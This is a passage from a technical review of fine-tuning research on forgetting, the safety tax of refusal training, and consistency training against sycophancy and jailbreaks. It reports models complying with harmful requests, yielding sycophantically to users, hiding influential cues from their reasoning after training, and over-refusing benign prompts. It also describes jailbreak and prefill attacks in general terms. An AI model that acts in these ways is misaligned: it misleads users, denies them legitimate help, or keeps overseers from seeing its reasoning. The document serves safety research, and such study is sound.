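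In one experiment, researchers trained a network by RL and then used its outputs as SFT targets for a second network. The second network matched the first on both digits and clothing, within noise. SFT can therefore preserve old abilities as well as RL does if it has suitable targets, and the choice of targets matters more than the training algorithm.

Stored refusals that all open with the same sentence are like the labels that assign 0 to every even digit. The sentence may be acceptable, but the model has to abandon its other acceptable openings to match it.

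RL tends to find solutions near the original model because it can only reinforce responses that the model already gives. A short calculation shows how. Let p be the model's distribution over answers, and p(correct) the total probability of the correct ones. Any distribution q that contains only correct answers satisfies

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p among correct answers) − ln p(correct).

The last term does not depend on q, so the divergence is smallest when q has the same proportions as p among the correct answers. A developer gets this distribution by sampling answers from the model and throwing away the wrong ones. In the digit example, the smallest divergence is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, whereas always answering 0 gives ln(1/0.16) ≈ 1.83.

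RL repeats this selection in small steps, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it ends at the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the starting one. They call this tendency RL's Razor. Neural networks do not generally meet these conditions, so the proof does not guarantee the result for them. The proof also measures closeness with KL(tuned‖base), while KL(base‖tuned) was the best predictor of forgetting. In ParityMNIST, however, KL(tuned‖base) predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93.

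### Negative examples and selective updates

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting, but explains it differently. The team trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on seven image-question tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy on the earliest task had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT, but only from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO. SFT also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.5% to 30.6%. Even SFT on all seven tasks at once lowered it to 33.2%, so training on the tasks in sequence was not the main cause.

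Shenfeld and colleagues describe this rival account as one about negative examples, which are incorrect answers whose probability training lowers. GRPO learns from negative examples and SFT does not. To test the idea, they compared four methods on the chemistry task, two of which use negative examples and two of which do not:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
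|---|---|---|
| The model as it now is | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Other models | SFT: heavy forgetting | SimPO: heavy forgetting |

1–0 Reinforce raises the probability of the model's own correct answers and does not train on incorrect ones. SimPO trains the model to give a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one. The table shows that the results depended heavily on the source of the answers and little on whether negative examples were added.

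The comparison of SFT with 1–0 Reinforce is the most relevant to self-generated targets. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that 1–0 Reinforce amounts to sampling answers from the model and doing SFT on the correct ones. Both methods therefore train only on correct answers. The main difference is that the SFT answers came from GPT-4o, while in 1–0 Reinforce the student generated new ones during training. GPT-4o's answers were presumably at least as well reasoned, but training on them caused more forgetting.

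In the June 2026 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues base their case on the claim that RL updates a model selectively, rather than on negative examples. If all of the model's answers to a question earn the same reward, GRPO makes no update. SFT always pushes the model towards the stored answer, even when the question is far too hard for the model.

The four-way comparison does not rule this out. 1–0 Reinforce also makes no update when every answer is wrong, and its updates cancel out on average when every answer is right. The two explanations may partly overlap, since a model that learns only from its own correct answers cannot learn from questions it always gets wrong.

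RL can also learn less of a new task than SFT does. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, Lai and colleagues' original model scored 21.8%. SFT raised the score to 62.2%, but GRPO, an RL method, raised it only to 41.3%. Some of RL's advantage in remembering may come from learning less where the model starts out weak.

### How well KL predicts forgetting elsewhere

Later results partly support the link between KL and forgetting. *GFT* (2026) found the expected order on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, with SFT showing both the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting. Chen and colleagues also found smaller divergences and less forgetting with GRPO than with SFT, but the correlation between KL and forgetting across all their models, methods and tasks was only 0.52, equivalent to an R² of about 0.27 in a linear fit.

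Part of the gap may come from how Chen and colleagues calculated the figure. They estimated KL from 100 examples and pooled tasks with very different KL values. One model's KL was 3 after SFT on multiple-choice questions and 896 after SFT on arithmetic puzzles, but its losses on other tasks were much closer, at 14.0 and 19.5 points respectively. KL may be useful for comparing training runs on the same task but not across tasks.

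*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that seems to contradict the link between KL divergence and forgetting. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with either RL or SFT. The RL model kept more of its older abilities than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. They also identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model relied on to answer the questions. The RL model still relied on about 68% of them and the SFT model on 52%.

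But the experiment differs from Shenfeld and colleagues' in two ways. The researchers started RL from the SFT model, so the experiment does not compare RL and SFT from a common starting point. They also measured KL on the older tasks, whereas the proposed law concerns KL on the new task. The result is a reason not to treat just any KL figure as a measure of damage, but it does not refute the law.

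Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on a new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models. None of their tasks involved refusals.

### The safety tax

Evidence from safety training itself comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-Instruct to reason. That training had made the model much better at mathematics and science, but also much more willing to answer harmful questions.

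The researchers used SFT to make it safe again, with five passes through 1,000 examples. They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of thought from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They then tested reasoning on three benchmarks, and tested safety by asking the models 1,000 harmful questions and having another model judge the answers.

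| Model | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | GPQA | MATH-500 | Mean | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving it worse on all three benchmarks than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. Huang and colleagues called this loss the safety tax and concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable when developers train for the two in sequence.

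In its formal definition of the tax, *SAVeR²* (2026) attributes the whole capability loss to safety training and does not distinguish the loss caused by becoming safe from the loss caused by learning from unsuitable examples.

Another of Huang and colleagues' results suggests that safety training can reduce a model's reasoning ability without making it safer. When they trained a third model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

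A model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs lost only 1.0 point on GPQA after fine-tuning on SafeChain. Since the SafeChain examples came from a closely related model, Huang and colleagues conjectured that safety data closer to a model's own distribution might do less damage. The evidence was thin, because the model may have forgotten little only because it learned little from the safety data. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%, a smaller drop than s1.1-32B's.

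Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the conjecture more directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same series, rewrite the reasoning and answers of existing safety examples in its own words. They kept the original if the rewrite was too long or contained commentary on the task. They then trained the model on either the original or the rewritten examples, with identical settings.

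| Dataset | Reasoning accuracy, original wording | Reasoning accuracy, reworded | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Before safety training, the model had a reasoning accuracy of 57.8% and gave safe responses 38.3% of the time. Rewording the DirectRefusal examples therefore reduced the tax from 39.3 points to 9.1, although the prompts and the decisions to refuse stayed the same. It also made the model somewhat less safe, mostly against WildJailbreak's attacks, where the share of safe responses fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. The tax also fell for a 32-billion-parameter model, from 21.4 points with the original examples to 8.3 with the reworded ones.

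The quality of the targets can't easily explain these gains, since the model rewrote the examples without help from a stronger one. But rewording DirectRefusal changes more than its style. The original repeats one short piece of reasoning a thousand times, and a model could learn from it to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. If it did, it would be imitating a bad habit, which is a problem with the quality of the targets.

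STAR-1, which contains more careful reasoning about each request, provides a rough comparison. Its original version did far less damage than DirectRefusal, and rewording it recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost. Unfamiliar wording therefore seems to be one cause of the safety tax, but much of the extra damage from DirectRefusal may come from its short, repetitive reasoning.

Xie and colleagues also measured how similar each model's answers to mathematics problems were to the original model's. Adding more of the original DirectRefusal examples generally lowered both similarity and accuracy, and replacing them with reworded ones generally raised both. This is only weak evidence that distance causes the loss, because a model that has become bad at mathematics will write different answers anyway.

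Much of the damage may also be unnecessary. Just ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% for the full thousand. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of original examples to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, a large loss for a small further gain in safety. However, a small dataset does not prevent over-refusal, since even ten examples made the model refuse about half of the safe prompts in XSTest.

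## Consistency training, and the direct test of old against fresh responses

Instead of rewording old responses, a developer can discard them and have the model write new ones. Consistency training does this for requests that a model handles well when the prompt is clean but badly when it is wrapped. The model's response to the clean prompt becomes its training target for the wrapped one. Irpan and colleagues trained five models this way and compared them with models trained on older models' responses, a direct test of capability staleness.

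### How bias-augmented consistency training works

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) to stop models from reasoning their way to whatever answer the user seems to want. It is ordinary SFT with an unusual pairing of prompts and responses. For a simple sum, it works like this:

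1. Take a clean prompt, such as "What is 17 + 25? (A) 32 (B) 42".
2. Sample the model's own answer. It adds the numbers and picks (B).
3. Keep the answer if it is good enough to learn from.
4. Write a wrapped prompt by putting a cue in front of the question, such as "I like answer (A), but see what you get."
5. Fine-tune the model to give the saved answer to the wrapped prompt. Irpan and colleagues make one pass through the data.

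Suppose the model picks (B) 95% of the time on the clean prompt but only 30% of the time after the user's remark. The token "B" in a saved answer then adds −ln 0.3 = 1.20 to the loss. Over many samples, 95% of the saved answers pick (B), so the loss is lowest when the model also picks (B) 95% of the time after the remark.

The rest of the saved answer is in the model's own words and adds little to the loss. Ten other tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, would add 1.05 in total, and "B" would account for more than half of the loss. An older model's working might be just as correct but less familiar to the new model. If the new model gives ten tokens of that working a probability of 0.3 each, they add 12.0, and "B" accounts for only 9% of the loss. Most of the training then goes into copying the older model's wording.

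The check in step 3 depends on the task. For jailbreaks, the developer must confirm that the model refused the clean request. For sycophancy, Chua and colleagues kept wrong answers as well as right ones, so they needed no answer key. A model that gets a sum wrong on its own still becomes more consistent if it learns to give the same wrong answer whatever the user suggests. However, the training can also make a model consistently unsafe.

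Chua and colleagues chose the user's suggestion at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it were always wrong, a model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, which is no better than always agreeing. Irpan and colleagues describe training prompts in which the user prefers an incorrect answer, and they tested the models only with incorrect suggestions. Their sycophancy scores would therefore not reveal whether a model had learned to avoid users' suggestions.

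BCT can also teach a model not to mention a cue, because answers to clean prompts never mention one. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that models mentioned cues less often after BCT, even when the cues had changed their answers.

### The original experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo

Chua and colleagues applied BCT to GPT-3.5-Turbo with 10,000 pairs based on science and reasoning questions. The model reasoned step by step in half of the pairs and answered directly in the other half. They added 10,000 of the model's responses to ordinary instructions to preserve its ability to follow them. They also trained a control model on its own answers to prompts that contained no user suggestions.

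The researchers measured how much more often a model picked a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it than when the user didn't. On new sets of questions, this difference fell from 23 percentage points to 3 with BCT and to 16 with the control. BCT also helped with some cues that were not in the training data. The share of correct answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo abandoned when a user asked "Are you sure?" fell from 50% to 17%. But BCT hardly reduced the model's tendency to change its judgment of which of two texts was better when their order was swapped.

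BCT changed the model's accuracy on clean questions little. It was 62.9% before training, 61.5% after BCT and 61.1% after the control training, differences within the margin of error. Accuracy fell more on tasks that require the model to go along with something that looks wrong, such as repeating a sentence with its mistakes intact. On these, it dropped from 52.4% to 45.0% after BCT and to 49.5% after the control training. BCT may have taught the model to ignore too much of what users write.

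Irpan and colleagues later used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers as their stale targets, so answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had generated for its own training became outdated examples for other models. Many of these answers were wrong. When GPT-3.5-Turbo reasoned step by step, its accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 91.1% across the sets of training questions, with an average of about 78% weighted by the size of each set. Training a model on its own wrong answers does little harm, because it was already likely to give them. But many of these mistakes would have been new to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model.

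### Activation consistency training and the two baselines

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which changes how a model processes a prompt and needs no target responses. As a language model reads, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds to it. ACT records these numbers, the activations, while the original model reads the clean prompt. It then trains the model to produce the same activations for the wrapped prompt:

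loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h₀ represents the activations of the frozen original model, h represents those of the model in training, and the average is over layers and tokens. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but a two-number example shows the calculation. If the activations for one token were (1.0, 2.0) on the clean prompt and (1.3, 1.6) on the wrapped one, the squared distance would be 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

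The loss covers only the matching run of tokens at the end of the two prompts, because training on every token made the models unstable. In the example above, these are the tokens of the sum. Many jailbreaks also rewrite the end of the request, which leaves ACT fewer tokens to train on.

Before training, the researchers tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it read the wrapped one. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying them at only one layer raised the figure from 49% to just 65%, so they applied ACT to all layers.

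One of the two baselines, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model to make a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred response was the model's answer to the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its answer to the wrapped prompt. DPO therefore used fresh responses, as BCT did, but it also trained the model against its bad answers. The other baseline, "SFT (stale)", used the same procedure as BCT with responses from an older model.

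### Results on sycophancy

In the sycophancy experiment, the stale targets were the GPT-3.5-Turbo answers, while BCT and DPO used each model's own answers to the clean questions. The researchers tried several learning rates for each method and selected the run with the best harmonic mean of sycophancy avoidance and MMLU accuracy. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two scores, so a model has to do well on both to get a high one.

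The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion. The second is its accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions. Most of the 95% confidence intervals extend about one point either way.

| Model | Untrained | SFT (stale) | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
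| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

BCT gave a higher MMLU score than stale SFT on all five models, though on Gemma 3 4B the difference was within the margin of error. It also reduced sycophancy more on every model except Gemma 2 2B, where the two tied.

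The damage from the stale answers varied widely by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 23.9 points on MMLU and Gemma 2 2B lost 8.2, but Gemma 3 27B lost only 1.7 and Gemma 3 4B 0.6. In their post, Irpan and colleagues call the extremely stale data catastrophic, which fits Flash but not the two Gemma 3 models.

Stale SFT did no harm to Gemma 2 27B, but it didn't reduce sycophancy either. The selected run may simply have used a learning rate too low to change the model much. Choosing the best run for each method tends to hide damage, since a run that teaches the model nothing can beat one that harms it. BCT raised the same model's sycophancy avoidance by 9.6 points without lowering its MMLU score, so the fresh answers were clearly more useful for this model.

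Fresh responses didn't make every method work. DPO used them and preserved Flash's MMLU score, but Flash became more sycophantic, avoiding the user's wrong suggestion 73.0% of the time, down from 86.0%.

### Did the stale answers make Flash more sycophantic?

Stale SFT also seems to have made Flash more sycophantic, since its avoidance score fell from 86.0% to 81.4%. But a model that makes more mistakes will sometimes pick the user's wrong answer by chance. MMLU questions have three wrong options, so if a model's mistakes are evenly spread, it picks each wrong option in a third of them. GPT-3.5-Turbo's results roughly fit this assumption. Chua and colleagues found that it answered 61.7% of clean questions correctly and picked the wrong option they were tracking 12.5% of the time, close to the expected 12.8%.

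Applying the same calculation to Flash gives these estimates:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Picks the suggested wrong answer | Expected by chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.0% | 3.2% | 10.8 points |
| SFT (stale) | 18.6% | 11.2% | 7.4 points |
| BCT | 10.8% | 3.6% | 7.2 points |

By this estimate, stale SFT reduced Flash's responsiveness to the user's suggestions about as much as BCT did. The old answers may have taught the model to resist those suggestions, as intended, while making it worse at finding the right answer, which would be an almost pure case of capability staleness.

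### Poor answers or unfamiliar ones?

If the models had taken on GPT-3.5-Turbo's level of ability, their MMLU scores should have moved towards GPT-3.5-Turbo's score. Chua and colleagues measured that at 67.9%, though on only 150 questions, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. Flash fits this explanation closely, since its score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

The Gemma models do not fit this pattern. Gemma 2 2B started at 61.0%, below GPT-3.5-Turbo, so training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers should have helped it or at least done no harm, but its score fell to 52.8%. Gemma 2 27B started nine points above GPT-3.5-Turbo and stayed there. Gemma 3 27B started more than 13 points above it and lost less than two points.

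Unfamiliar wording could explain why Gemma 2 2B got worse after training on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a stronger model, and the experiments on safety tax and forgetting make that plausible. It doesn't obviously explain why the same answers didn't make Gemma 2 27B worse. Measuring the probability each model assigned to those answers before training would help test the explanation, but Irpan and colleagues don't report it. The learning rates of the selected runs may also have differed, which could account for much of the variation between models.

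A low enough learning rate would have left Flash almost unchanged, with a harmonic mean near the untrained model's 0.881, yet the best stale run scored 0.732. Either the sweep didn't include such a low rate, or the validation data was misleading about the runs. The fall of 23.9 points therefore measures the effect of these answers at one chosen setting, and a lower rate might have done less damage.

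### Results on jailbreaks

The jailbreak experiment was closer to what a developer might do, because the stale responses came from the previous generation of the same model family. Gemma 3 was trained on Gemma 2's responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The researchers wrapped requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful instructions, in several kinds of jailbreak. Between 830 and 1,330 examples passed their filter, depending on how readily the model refused.

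They tested the trained models on jailbroken versions of the plainly harmful requests in ClearHarm and on jailbreak attempts from WildguardTest. All figures are percentages. Lower is better in the two attack columns, and higher is better in the last two, which measure over-refusal.

| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | WildguardTest attacks that succeeded | XSTest prompts answered | WildJailbreak benign prompts answered |
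|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 4B**, untrained | 88.8 | 51.4 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| SFT (stale) | 3.9 | 18.7 | 83.7 | 81.9 |
| DPO | 20.8 | 23.6 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| ACT | 72.4 | 43.2 | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| BCT | 33.7 | 20.3 | 86.0 | 92.4 |
| **Gemma 3 27B**, untrained | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| SFT (stale) | 6.1 | 17.4 | 83.3 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 5.6 | 14.1 | 86.0 | 76.2 |
| ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
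| BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash**, untrained | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| SFT (stale) | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

The two Gemma 2 models had no stale baseline. BCT reduced the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 54.4% to 2.1% for the 2B model and from 71.3% to 3.5% for the 27B model.

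Stale SFT compared much better with BCT here than in the sycophancy experiment. On Gemma 3 4B, it let through 3.9% of ClearHarm attacks, compared with 33.7% for BCT. On Flash, it let through more attacks than BCT but answered 87.5% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 73.1% for BCT.

BCT blocked more attacks than stale SFT on Flash, while stale SFT blocked more on both Gemma 3 models. On all three models, the method that blocked more attacks also refused more benign prompts. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from how strongly each run trained the model to refuse. Irpan and colleagues note that other BCT settings for Flash gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

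The researchers selected runs by the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness on separate validation sets. Applying the same formula to the average test scores in the table gives a rough overall comparison:

| Model | SFT (stale) | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.6 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.0 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.2 | 83.9 |

Stale SFT scores higher than BCT on two models and lower on one, and the helpfulness half of these scores comes from fewer than 200 prompts. This evidence alone gives a developer little reason to prefer either source of targets.

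Although the benign test sets were small, the difference on Flash was probably not due to chance. Stale SFT led BCT on WildJailbreak by about 15 prompts out of 105, and a standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.01. The 95% intervals, 80.8–93.3% for stale SFT and 64.4–81.7% for BCT, overlap slightly, which can happen even when a difference is statistically significant. On Gemma 3 27B, however, BCT led on WildJailbreak by 19.5 points.

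The older models' caution may explain some of the results for Gemma 3. Before this training, the two Gemma 2 models answered 69.8% and 74.4% of the XSTest prompts, while the two Gemma 3 models answered 89.5% and 93.0%. Training on the older models' refusals might have made Gemma 3 more cautious, which would explain both the blocked attacks and the extra refusals. If so, Gemma 3 was learning an older standard for when to refuse from the stale data, as in specification staleness. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the training prompts were all harmful, so the effect would have had to spread from harmful requests to benign ones.

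ACT blocked fewer attacks than BCT on every model but usually caused less over-refusal. Training Flash with both gave results close to those of BCT alone. The average attack success rate was 6.6%, compared with 5.7% for BCT, and the model answered almost the same share of benign prompts. The researchers suspect that BCT's much larger loss outweighed ACT's.

BCT and ACT seem to work differently. During sycophancy training on Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even as the model's answers became more alike. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also found a distinct mechanism for BCT when comparing it with ACT and two new methods that match other internal quantities.

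BCT's advantage over ACT on jailbreaks may not generalize. In Gautam and colleagues' tests on five open models, one of the new methods, which matches the model's attention patterns, reduced jailbreaks the most, though its lead over ACT was within the margin of error. But only BCT stopped prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply.

### Ability after jailbreak training

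As a second measure of ability, Irpan and colleagues ran MMLU on the models they had trained to resist jailbreaks. They don't report scores for the untrained models alongside these results, so the second column uses the untrained scores from the sycophancy experiment.

| Model | Untrained | SFT (stale) | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.4% | 81.1% | 82.7% |
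| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.3% | 84.9% | 85.4% |

Models trained on stale data scored lower in all three cases, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The confidence intervals overlap for Gemma 3 4B and Flash and just touch for Gemma 3 27B. If stale and fresh data were equally good, stale data would score lower on all three models by chance one time in eight. The pattern supports capability staleness, but the effect is small and uncertain.

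On Flash, the choice of targets affected the score much less than the training itself did. If the untrained score is comparable, stale SFT lowered the score by 5.4 points and BCT by 4.9, so fresh targets avoided less than a tenth of the loss. Sycophancy training with BCT had lowered Flash's score by only 1.2 points. Perhaps training on a thousand refusals disrupts a model's other abilities more than training on answers to quiz questions does, even when the model wrote the refusals itself.

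Other researchers have seen larger losses after BCT. Han and colleagues report a 28-point drop on MATH-500 in one case, which they avoided by having the model write new responses throughout training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), models averaged 25.7% on MMLU after BCT, about what guessing would give, compared with about 52% after several other consistency methods. Fresh targets can remove one source of damage, but the method of training on them still matters.

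### Why the two experiments disagree

Irpan and colleagues call their evidence on capability staleness mixed. They suggest the jailbreak data may not have been old enough to do harm. GPT-3.5-Turbo was much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was only one generation behind. They also say over-refusal may be a poor measure of ability.

The experiments differed in other ways that could matter as much. Chua and colleagues' dataset had 10,000 pairs, roughly ten times as many as the jailbreak dataset, so the stale answers had more chances to change the models. The sycophancy targets were answers to multiple-choice questions, as in MMLU. A model that learned GPT-3.5-Turbo's way of working through such questions would use it directly in the test. Refusals contain no worked answers, so they could affect MMLU only indirectly.

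Even within the sycophancy experiment, the GPT-3.5-Turbo answers differed from Flash's own in age, model family, style and quality. The result shows that a particular set of old answers can badly damage a strong model, but not which of these differences caused the damage or whether answers become harmful just by getting older.

Further training runs could separate these causes. Removing GPT-3.5-Turbo's wrong answers would show how much of the damage came from its mistakes. Having Flash reword the remaining answers, without changing their conclusions, would show how much came from unfamiliar wording. A third set of targets could come from another company's model of about the same age and ability as Flash. If training on those targets also did damage, switching to a newer teacher wouldn't be enough to solve the problem.

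The results give a developer a strong reason not to reuse answers from a much older, unrelated model, but a much weaker reason to discard the previous generation's refusals. On Flash, training on those refusals lowered MMLU by about half a point compared with training on fresh ones, and it caused less over-refusal. A developer might still replace them if the response guidelines have changed, but this comparison did not test that case.

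### Models that reason before they answer

All the Flash results come from runs with thinking mode off, so Flash answered without first writing a long chain of thought. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, describe such reasoning as the default for difficult tasks. A BCT target for a reasoning model includes the whole chain of thought and the final answer, and can be thousands of tokens long.

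The choice between old and fresh responses may matter more for reasoning models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers contain at most a short explanation, so training a reasoning model on them could teach it to skip most of its thinking. Training on the short, fixed reasoning in DirectRefusal did severe damage of this sort. But a model that thinks privately before it answers might recover from a clumsy answer style, as long as training doesn't alter its thinking.

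Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models against jailbreaks with BCT and ACT. For each model, they used about 100 pairs of clean and wrapped prompts, plus 100 ordinary prompts to preserve usefulness. Both methods greatly reduced the success of existing jailbreaks, and MMLU scores stayed within a few points of the untrained models' scores. When they trained a separate attacker against each model, ACT resisted attacks better than BCT on most models.

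The models wrote all of the BCT targets themselves, including the reasoning, so the study has no stale responses to compare them with. It does suggest that the drop in MMLU scores from BCT can also be modest in models that reason, at least with a small dataset and ordinary prompts mixed in. Irpan and colleagues left out such extra data to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding benign prompts would reduce the over-refusal they saw.

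## Getting safe targets from a model that still complies with harmful requests

Consistency training works only when a model responds well to the clean prompt. If a model writes a phishing email even when a user plainly asks for one, it has no good response of its own to copy. Irpan and colleagues filtered out such requests, so their training omitted the ones that the models handled worst.

Many reasoning models comply with plainly harmful requests, because learning to solve problems can weaken the refusals they learned earlier. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. It gave harmful answers to 82.1% of the requests in StrongReject, a safety benchmark. A developer could train such a model on refusals from a safer one, but this could erode its abilities. ThinkSafe, the method Lee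 and colleagues propose, instead instructs the unsafe model to refuse, saves its responses and trains it to respond that way without the instruction.

### Can an unsafe model recognise a harmful request?

ThinkSafe assumes that a model can still recognize harmful requests even when it complies with them. The best evidence comes from *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which made DeepSeek's R1-Distill models skip their reasoning by starting each response with an empty chain of thought. The share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 99.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.2% to 95.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. This method did not change the weights, so the models must already have been able to refuse.

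Instructions can have a similar effect. According to *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), R1-Distill models refused fewer than 20% of the unsafe requests in XSTest. Inserting safety instructions into their reasoning raised the refusal rate sharply, in one setup to about 87%, higher than GPT-4o's.

*SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2025) examined what a model writes just before it complies with a jailbreak. Reasoning models usually begin by restating the request. The researchers collected 148 restatements from successful attacks on an 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model that already had some safety training. When they showed the model only its own restatement, it judged 80.4% of the requests to be unsafe. However, the test contained no safe requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

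All these models had some earlier exposure to refusals. Lee and colleagues warn that a base model without any safety training may lack this ability. A developer would then need an outside teacher or reinforcement learning first.

### How ThinkSafe works

The method takes its prompts from SafeChain, a dataset of about 18,000 harmful and 22,000 benign prompts, and discards the responses that came with them.

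1. Put an instruction in front of each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
2. Sample one response from a frozen copy of the model, including its chain of thought.
3. Sample one response to each benign prompt without the instruction.
4. Have a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, read each prompt and response, and throw out the responses it considers unsafe.
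5. Remove the instruction, so that each accepted refusal follows the original harmful prompt.
6. Fine-tune the model on all the accepted responses, with three passes through the data.

Lee and colleagues call the first step refusal steering. With the instruction in place, the classifier accepted the great majority of responses, even from small models. It rejected 4.8% of the responses to harmful prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, and 0.2% of those from Qwen3-8B. R1-Distill-1.5B did worst, with rejection rates of 12.9% on harmful prompts and 11.0% on benign ones.

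Simple instructions worked best. Putting the same instruction after the prompt made little difference, but asking Qwen3-0.6B to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing led to a less safe model. For a related method, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that the best instructions were those that most often turned an unsafe response into a safe one before training.

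The classifier checks only whether a response is safe, so the model also trains on its own mistakes in benign answers, as it does in bias-augmented consistency training. Llama-Guard-3 also judged the trained models' responses in the safety tests, which could have favoured a method that uses it as a filter. But when Lee and colleagues filtered the data with a different classifier, WildGuard, the results hardly changed.

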